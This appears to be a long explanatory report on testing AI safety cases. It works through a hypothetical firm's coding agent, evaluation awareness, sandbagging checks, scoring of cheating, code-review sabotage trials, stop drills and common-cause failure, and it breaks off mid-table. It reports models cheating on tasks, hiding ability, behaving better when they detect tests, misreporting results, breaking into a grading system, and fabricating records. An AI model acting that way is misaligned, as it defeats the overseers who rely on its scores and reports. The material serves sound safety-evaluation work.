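Questions that work for one model may not work for another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. An earlier benchmark had put the same five questions to every model, but Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model from a list of 20. On data they had not used to choose the questions, the tailored sets matched or improved on the fixed set for the four models they checked. Questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another.

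Evaluators often lack the time to test models well. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biology skills, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

To check for weak elicitation, the reviewer asks someone to try harder and sees how much the score rises. Larkfield gives the evaluator three more weeks, and the evaluator adds a debugging tool and allows 20 attempts at each program. The agent now solves nine of the 40, up from two. If the score is still rising when the time runs out, Larkfield can't treat it as the agent's limit.

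A longer test costs more and may delay a release. A developer that can't run one can add a safety margin to the measured score instead. If quadrupling the effort on similar tests has usually doubled the score, the safety case should assume a score at least twice the one measured.

### Sandbagging

More effort and better tools may not reveal what a model can do if it is sandbagging. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had used no technique to counter sandbagging and had not worked out how much its conclusion would change if some of the results were too low.

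The objection is serious because the top-level claim was supposed to hold even for a misaligned model. Such a model would have a reason to fail tests of its awareness, and passing or failing on purpose might require only a little of the awareness the tests are meant to detect.

Mallen told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of any very long-term goal. That makes strategic sandbagging less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the next model may be different.

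A developer can check whether a model is hiding an ability by briefly training a copy of it on solved examples. If it is, the training may bring the ability out and the score may jump. Larkfield trains a copy of its agent on 30 solved examples, and the copy solves ten of the 40 programs instead of nine, so there is little sign of hidden ability.

But this result is informative only if the method would have exposed a sandbagging model. Larkfield therefore takes an older model that solves 20 of the programs, trains it to fail them on purpose, and gives it to a second team. If brief training brings the score back to about 20, the method works at least on this artificial case. A model that had learned to sandbag on its own might be harder to expose.

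Larkfield can also compare the agent's results on the skill test with its results on similar work that doesn't look like a security test. If the agent easily finds equally subtle bugs in ordinary code, its low score on the planted flaws may be due to sandbagging, or the agent may be worse at exploiting bugs than at finding them.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness matters most for tests of behaviour. For instance, Larkfield's estimate of a 2% chance of a serious escape depends partly on a test of whether the agent respects its permissions. If the agent respects them only when it recognises a test, the estimate is too low.

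Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues' benchmark measures the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

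Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has therefore also looked for awareness in its models' internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the model would behave better or worse in real use, or by how much.

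A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers.

In a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones.

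The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the second case, they presumably treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases and that six models are a small sample.

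The simplest check is to run a test twice, changing only how obvious it is that the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A developer who used only the labelled version would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task.

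This check can miss an effect if the model already suspects a test in both versions, so Larkfield also compares the test with real use. In 1,000 test tasks, the agent exceeded its permissions twice, or 0.2% of the time. Larkfield estimates from its sampling of real activity that there are about 400 such cases in 36,000 tasks a month, or 1.1%. The difference may be due to the model's awareness of being tested, or the test tasks may have been easier. Larkfield should use the higher rate whichever explanation is correct.

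A developer can make a test more realistic by building it from records of real work, but the model may still detect inconsistencies in a tool's simulated replies. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so Larkfield has to repeat the comparison for each new model.

### Faulty scoring

Even if a model does its best and behaves normally, the evaluator may score the results wrongly. One difficulty is how to score cheating, which METR faced when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR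 (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives too low an estimate if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives too high an estimate if the model couldn't. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

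METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. If METR had published only the first row, a safety case could have cited 11.3 hours without any sign of the problem.

Whether cheating counts as success also depends on the claim being tested. METR wanted to know how well the model writes software, so it did not count exploits as solutions. Larkfield wants to know whether its agent can break out of a sandbox. In three runs of the skill test, the agent broke into the evaluator's grading system and copied the answer. The evaluator recorded these runs as failures, but for Larkfield's purpose they are successes, and arguably the most worrying ones, because nobody had planted the flaws the agent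 used. Counting them, the agent succeeded on 12 of the 40 programs.

The reviewer looks for such errors by reading a random sample of full records, both passes and failures, and scoring them without seeing the original result. The reviewer should also compare what the model did with what it said it did. When peralice first looked at some runs that the grading software had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account was so convincing that the software seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the software was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its code. A hurried reviewer would have changed a correct score to a wrong one.

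### Flawed test items

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. A task may be impossible, have an ambiguous instruction, or accept only one of several correct answers, so capable models score too low. Scores can also be too high, for example when a task's answer was in the model's training data.

Published tests can still have such flaws. Li and colleagues dropped a question from the earlier benchmark on evaluation awareness because it was based on the assumption that real use always involves a human user. A model relying on that assumption would have mistaken an automatic email-sorting system for a test. peralice used a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tests for coding agents, that was already known to have exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited them.

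An inability claim depends on the tasks the model failed, so Larkfield audits those first. It asks an engineer who did not write the test to solve each of the 28 remaining programs, with the evaluator's notes if necessary. Larkfield then removes six programs that are impossible to solve because other software in the test environment blocks the planted flaw.

| Stage | Programs solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
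| The evaluator's August report | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| After better elicitation | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| After correcting the scoring | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| After removing impossible programs | 12 of 34 | 35% |

The engineer should also check the 12 successes, since an audit of the failures alone can only raise the score. In this example, all 12 are genuine.

### Staff surveys and expert judgement

As models improve, they may pass so many of a developer's tests that the tests can no longer show what the models cannot do. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

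In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance, they could all have chosen that answer, and their unanimity would not have justified calling the risk very low. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same problem.

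The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher level of risk. The main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also hadn't followed up in the same way with those who gave the reassuring answer, some of whom may also have misread the question.

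One of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative, and expected the company to correct this.

METR also doubted that staff can judge these things accurately, because its controlled trials had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, according to the model's system card, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). People in different jobs may really benefit to different degrees, but a range that wide makes an average hard to interpret.

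METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot have evidence from its public use, so METR's agreement does not make the original argument adequate.

Larkfield could do better with a small panel of experts. It asks eight security engineers separately for the probability that the agent can escape, and lets them give any percentage. Each also predicts the results of 20 tests that Larkfield will run the following week. If events that an engineer gives a 10% chance happen about half the time, Larkfield should give little weight to that engineer's 1% estimate for an escape. However, someone who is good at predicting next week's tests may still be wrong about a rare disaster. METR recommends simpler changes to the survey, such as neutral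 wording, more participants, and an answer option like "<1% chance". It also recommends describing how much access participants had to the model and for how long.

### When a test can't be trusted

If a test measures something real but too limited, the author can narrow the claim to fit it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case suggest this where tests cover only the base model, without the tools and memory it would have in use. The narrower claim may be well supported, but it may also be too narrow to settle whether to deploy the model, as with the claim that it failed five particular tests.

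The author can also add a different kind of evidence. Ten more tests of the same type would share the weaknesses of the first ten, and a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others. OpenAI says it measures alignment by combining fixed tests with monitoring of real activity and audits by agents that use a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. Such audits are useful for finding problems, but a clean audit, like a clean test, is weaker evidence if the model noticed it was being investigated.

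Larkfield cannot repair its skill test. The agent solved 35% of the programs and broke into the grading system, so the claim that it cannot find unknown flaws is false. Larkfield removes the test from the dependency register and checks what evidence still supports the sandbox. The main evidence left is the two-week escape trial, but that trial is also valid only if the agent did its best, and the agent has since shown that it can find flaws nobody planted.

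Removing the need for the trial would help more than running it for longer. Larkfield moves the sandbox to separate computers with no network connection to its live systems or the internet, and an engineer carries approved code across by hand. This slows the work, and the code review remains as important as before. But an engineer can check that the connection is gone by inspecting the cables and radio hardware, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in a test.

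## Testing the people and the organisation

Larkfield has cut its coding agent off from live systems, so the company now relies mainly on its engineers to stop any harmful code the agent writes. Its only evidence that the engineers will catch such code is a policy that requires them to approve the agent's code.

A policy, a rota or a signature looks the same whether or not anyone does the job properly. So for each job the safety case assigns to staff, a reviewer should ask for evidence that would look different if the person stopped doing it.

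| Role | What the case assumes | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Engineers find harmful changes before they go live | Every change has an approval | The share of planted harmful changes that engineers catch |
| Judging alerts | The responder recognises serious alerts | Somebody closed every alert | Decisions on staged alerts mixed in with real ones |
| Stopping a run | The responder stops the agent in time, even when that is expensive | A written procedure | Times from unannounced drills |
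| Keeping secrets | Only people who need the access keys can read them | Signed confidentiality agreements | Access logs, and decoy keys that raise an alert when anyone uses them |
| Signing off the case | The head of safety has read and understood it | A signature | Unaided answers to questions about the case |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that tired or over-trusting staff check badly. Experiments support this warning, though most of them concern other kinds of work.

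### Why people miss rare problems

Psychologists have mostly studied checking through visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 experiment, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Their targets can be even rarer than in the experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

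Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering explains most of the misses. If so, an engineer can overlook a fault they know how to recognise, and more training in recognising faults may not help much.

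How often people miss something also depends on how precisely they know what they are looking for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for some specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When targets from the broad categories were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. Larkfield's engineers may be in a similar position, since they often see familiar bugs but almost never a change that quietly weakens security.

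The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

These percentages don't transfer directly to code review, because searching an image takes seconds, while an engineer may need several minutes to reason about a change. But Larkfield's reviewers also work under the conditions that make people miss targets, since most of what they see is harmless and there is rarely anything to find.

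Advice from a machine can make people worse at checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. Larkfield's engineers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and a misleading explanation could influence them in the same way.

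### What happens when AI writes the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the codebase. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

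By April 2026, output per engineer and the number of pull requests per reviewer had both nearly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. When people did review, they increasingly approved without comment. Yet the rates at which engineers later undid or fixed merged changes stayed flat.

The code may have been as good as before, perhaps because the AI wrote it well or because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Another possibility is that human review had never caught much. Or more faults may have got through unnoticed, and an invented example shows how that could leave the revert rate unchanged.

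| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 30 | 60 |
| Faulty changes that reviewers stop | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty changes that go live | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty changes that staff later notice and revert | 5 | 10 |
| Reverts per 1,000 changes submitted | 5 | 5 |

In this case, four times as many faults go live, but staff notice a smaller share of them because they know the code less well. He and colleagues can't rule this out with their data. They also caution that the merge rate is little evidence of quality. This makes sense, because a reviewer who approves everything unread would merge the most.

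The flat revert rate is therefore some reassurance about obvious faults, which break a product and lead someone to undo the change, but it is almost no evidence about sabotage, because a competent saboteur would write code that nobody sees a reason to revert. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on its use.

Research on open-source projects gives mixed evidence of how closely people review code written by or with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved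 faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments even if most changes get none. Someone may also read a change carefully without commenting.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Two people can't represent two companies, but if some of the reviewers work like this, a safety case that relies on code review needs better evidence than a policy requiring it.

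### Planting harmful changes

Larkfield can measure its code review directly by putting known harmful changes into the queue. Airports similarly use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that managers can see how many each screener finds.

Larkfield's engineers approve about 1,500 changes a week. Over 12 weeks, two security engineers plant 60 harmful changes among 18,000, or one in 300. If they planted all 60 in one afternoon, harmful changes would be common that day and the reviewers would probably catch more of them than usual. Even at one in 300, the test may overstate how well reviewers catch real sabotage, which is presumably much rarer.

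The engineer who moves approved code to the live systems has a printed list of the planted changes and removes any that pass review. Larkfield keeps the list off every computer the agent can reach, because an agent that could read it could detect when the reviewers were being tested.

The reviewers catch 39 of the 60, or 65%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 52% to 76%. The 65% is an average of widely different rates.

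| Planted changes | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults, such as a missing check on a password | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Disguised sabotage, such as a permission weakened across several files | 12 of 30 | 40% |

Larkfield's claim covers deliberate harm by the agent, so its safety case has to use the 40% figure. As with the monitor's staged incidents, even that figure covers only what the engineers could think of.

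Writing 60 convincing changes takes the two engineers several weeks, and the reviewers spend time on work that has no other use. The harm to trust may be greater, because people who discover that colleagues have been deceiving them may resent it or start treating every odd change as a trick. Larkfield therefore tells everyone beforehand that it will plant changes, without saying when, and reports only totals to managers.

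Anonymity can also weaken personal accountability. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. As a compromise, each reviewer could learn privately, soon after each planted change, whether they caught it. This would keep some accountability without turning the test into a performance rating. Feedback was also part of the only remedy that helped in the search experiments.

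### Review time and a second reviewer

Review time is easier to measure, because Larkfield's software already records when an engineer opens a change and when they approve it. Suppose a third of the approvals for changes longer than 300 lines came within a minute of the engineer opening the change. Nobody can review 300 lines properly in a minute, so those changes did not get the review the policy requires.

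A long review time proves much less, since the engineer may have opened the change and then done something else. Staff who know that managers look at review times can also leave a change open before approving it. Larkfield should use review time to find places where checking has broken down, and planted changes to measure how well it works elsewhere.

The same records show whether the policy is feasible. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 1,500 changes a week takes 375 hours, the full-time work of more than nine engineers. If Larkfield hasn't set aside that time, its reviewers can't be doing what the case assumes.

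Requiring two people to approve each change would double the hours to 750. If each reviewer catches 40% of disguised sabotage and their misses are independent, both miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%. But their misses may not be independent, because both read the same misleading explanation from the agent and each may relax because somebody else is also checking.

Experiments on pairs have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory study of mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer rare targets than people working alone. But Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people search together, one of seven remedies they tried, did not help. Larkfield therefore tests pairs on 30 new disguised changes, and they catch 15, or 50%. Larkfield had hoped for 64%, but with so few changes the shortfall could be due to chance.

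Giving the two people different jobs may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also cites a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. One of Larkfield's reviewers could look for ordinary bugs while the other asks only what the change would let the agent do. Larkfield could also apply RobotCorp's two-person rule only to changes to the monitor and permissions, to avoid doubling the work on everything else.

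### Unannounced stop drills

A responder may know how to stop the agent and still decide not to, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. A drill that everyone expects won't reveal this problem, because the right answer is obvious and stopping the agent has no downside.

Larkfield's safety team picks 12 random times over three months, including nights and weekends. At each time, the team sends a staged alert through the normal channel and records when the responder opens it, decides and presses the button. It also checks whether every session ended and the agent's keys stopped working. Some drills interrupt work that is expensive to interrupt.

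The responder stops the agent within 20 minutes in nine of the 12 drills. In two of the other three, the alert arrives at night while the responder's phone is on silent, which Larkfield can fix with a louder alarm and a second person on call. In the third, the responder spends half an hour looking for a manager to approve the stop, because the run has already cost $200,000. Larkfield then gives the responder written authority to stop any run and promises that nobody will be penalised for an unnecessary stop, and it can use the next drill to test whether staff believe that promise.

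Twelve drills can reveal a common problem, but they are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if all 12 had gone well, the true failure rate could have been as high as 22%, by the same formula used for a monitor with no misses.

Each drill also destroys some work, and stopping an agent halfway through an update can cause damage, so one person who knows about the drill watches and can call it off. The staff must treat every alert as real until someone tells them otherwise, or they may dismiss a real escape as another exercise. Frequent drills at 3 a.m. would also wear out the people whose attention the safety case depends on.

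### Insider risk

Planted changes and drills test people who are trying to do their jobs, but an insider misuses the access that comes with the job, perhaps for money or under threat. Carelessness can do similar damage. The UK government's National Protective Security Authority recommends assessing this risk role by role. Larkfield can then ask what a person in each role could do alone, without guessing which employees are untrustworthy.

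| Role | What one person could do alone | Who would notice | What Larkfield changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring engineer | Switch off a rule in the monitor | Perhaps the head of safety, in the monthly summary | A second person approves every change to the rules |
| Engineer who carries code across | Add files that nobody has reviewed | Nobody | A colleague compares the files with the approved list |
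| Platform engineer | Copy the access keys | Security staff, if they read the logs | Larkfield adds decoy keys that raise an alert when anyone uses them |

The third column is an assumption until somebody tests it. With the head of safety's permission, a monitoring engineer switches off an unimportant rule without telling colleagues. Nobody asks about it for nine days. In a real case, the agent could have worked for nine days without that part of the monitor.

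No such test can predict whether a particular employee will turn against the company. Checks before hiring cover only past behaviour, and serious cases are too rare for one company to estimate a rate. The assessment can only put an upper limit on what a single person could do and how long it would go unnoticed.

Surveillance can also discourage staff from speaking up if they think the insider-risk team reads their messages. A company depends on staff to report what they see. One of OpenAI's own teams, for example, was the first to see its agents using the improvised message board. Larkfield therefore records actions on a few sensitive systems, leaves private messages alone, and lets staff raise concerns with someone outside the insider-risk team.

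### The Nimrod safety case

Every person who signs a safety case may assume that somebody else has checked it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before.

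Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, spent two years investigating the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Three organisations shared the work on the safety case, and each failed in a different way.

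The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could carry both labels, as the hot pipe that probably caused the fire did. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, BAE Systems' customer, put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. In the final phase, the team judged the fire risk from the hot pipe "Tolerable".

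QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

According to Haddon-Cave, all three assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He was judging a single accident in hindsight, so his conclusion doesn't show how often safety cases fail like this. But the failures are well documented, and none was hard to detect. Anyone who counted the open hazards or asked QinetiQ's staff which reports they had read would have learned that the case wasn't finished.

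Larkfield can make the same checks on its own case. Someone who didn't write it counts the unresolved defeaters and compares the total with what the head of safety heard at the last meeting. They then pick five rows of the dependency register at random and ask each signatory to open the evidence and explain why it supports the claim. Larkfield can also leave a deliberate mistake in a draft, such as a test result for the wrong model, and see whether anybody objects before signing. It has to correct the draft before anyone uses it to make a decision. Using this exercise to embarrass people would damage trust.

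In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave recommended a "questioning culture", in which people routinely ask colleagues to explain, show or prove what they say. He also said safety cases should be short, easy to understand and written in-house. An organisation can hire an expert to do the analysis, but its own staff must understand enough to notice when the work is poor.

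In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The British military's current manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A decision-maker can read every page of a safety case and still not understand it, especially if an AI wrote much of the text. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that they understand the main safety case and its supporting analysis well enough to make the decision.

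The statement covers four subjects: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. Someone who knows the first three thoroughly could still be assessing the wrong decision. For example, Larkfield's head of safety might understand how safe the agent is over three months without having asked whether it should work on the monitoring software at all.

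For each subject, the decision-maker has to show five capabilities. The questions in the last column are for Larkfield's head of safety.

| Capability | What it means | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why does the case no longer need the skill test? |
| Explain | Tell the argument as a story in one's own words | How could harmful code still reach a customer? |
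| Predict | Say what would happen to the case if something changed | If half of all incidents happened in unmonitored overnight jobs, what share would staff stop? |
| Challenge | Think of plausible defeaters | Why might the result for planted changes be too high? |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support a decision | What would Larkfield need before it let the agent skip code review? |

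The correct answer to the question under "Predict" is that the share would fall from 62% to 34%. Questions with a definite answer are useful because speaking fluently isn't enough to answer them. Barrett and colleagues also suggest making the decision-maker defend the case without AI assistance, and showing them an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

Nobody can master every part of a large case, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust. For the latter, they must know what part it plays in the argument and why the people who produced it deserve that trust. QinetiQ's signature would have failed this test because its staff had no grounds for relying on reports they hadn't read.

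The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they don't understand, and records whether the decision depends on each item. The head of safety may not know how the monitor's software works, but this hardly matters if its measured recall is reliable. Not knowing how the team chose the 200 staged incidents is more serious, because the recall figure depends on that choice. The head of safety then has to find out how they were chosen, find good reasons to rely on someone else, or put off the decision. A vague feeling that something is wrong also goes into the statement, and it becomes a defeater if investigation doesn't resolve it.

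In their RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all five capabilities and all four subjects, but nobody took them. We therefore don't know whether a busy executive could complete them, or whether people who pass make better decisions. The statement could also become another document that somebody signs without thinking, or that an AI drafts. Larkfield can reduce that risk by having an outsider set and mark the questions, and by holding the test in a room without computers. This would take the head of safety perhaps two days and could be humiliating, so it would probably happen only if the chief executive took the test too.

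Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test, called a comprehension audit, for the people who do the work. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, however many agents contributed to it, and question the team responsible without letting them use AI. The team must collectively have a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. They must also know the results well, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field can.

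A team that fails the audit must stop work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the contribution. After repeated failures, the unit's authority to release anything is suspended and the company must withdraw affected releases. Auditing only a sample keeps the cost down, and the prospect of an audit may encourage others to read what they approve.

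A team could still study its code the night before the audit. A pass would then show that its members can understand the code, but not that they understood it when they approved it. Larkfield could give only an hour's notice and ask about changes that went live the same week.

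## Adding the safeguards together

Even working in pairs, Larkfield's engineers caught only half of the disguised sabotage in their review queue. The company therefore adds three automatic checks that every change must pass before it goes live. A scanner looks for known security flaws, an AI reviewer reads the code, and an AI tester runs it and looks for behaviour that nobody asked for. In separate trials, each check misses 10% of harmful changes. The safety case gives the chance of a harmful change getting past all three as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

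The multiplication is correct only if the checks fail independently, so that a change missed by one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. That is doubtful, because some changes are better disguised than others, and a change that gets past the scanner may well be a well-disguised one. If all three checks miss exactly the same changes, one in ten gets through and the second and third checks add nothing. Without evidence about how much the misses overlap, Larkfield can't claim a rate better than one in ten.

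### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

When several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In the nuclear and process industries, they often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables all of them together. If there are n safeguards and each fails with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is about

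βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes all the safeguards fail, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately at the same time. If a tenth of each of Larkfield's three checks' failures come from a shared cause, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. About one harmful change in 93 would then get through, more than ten times the rate in the safety case.

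| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Three checks all miss | Four checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 508 | 1 in 912 |
| 5% | 1 in 171 | 1 in 197 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 99 |
| 20% | 1 in 49 | 1 in 50 |

At a β of 10%, adding a fourth check that misses 10% of changes would barely help. Larkfield would gain much more by halving β, which would cut the share of changes that all three existing checks miss from 1 in 93 to 1 in 171.

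The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, while a real one might disable only two out of three. It also needs a value for β, which engineers can estimate for pumps and valves from records of past failures. AI developers have few such records. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that it is harder to assess how often AI safety mechanisms fail, and that hardware redundancy is less applicable to AI. A spare pump helps when the first one wears out, but a second copy of a program will usually fail on the same input as the first.

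*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, advises engineers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on correlation where possible. Larkfield can get such data by running the same harmful changes through all three checks. It collects 400, most of them adapted from published security flaws, and each check misses 40. If the checks were independent, an average of 0.4 changes would get past all three. Four get through, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 such trials. The best estimate of the share of harmful changes that get past all three checks is 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.3% to 2.5%.

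Counting the misses that each pair of checks has in common shows where the checks overlap. If the checks were independent, each pair would share about four misses. The scanner shares five with each of the others, but the AI reviewer and the AI tester share 12. Both run on the same model, so Larkfield starts by rebuilding one of them.

As with the monitor's staged incidents, the 1 in 100 figure applies only to harmful changes like those in the trial. Larkfield therefore has to find out why all three checks missed four of those changes.

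### Shared causes inside an AI developer

Some shared causes are easier to find by looking at how the developer built and tested its safeguards than by counting misses.

| Shared cause | How it defeats several safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|
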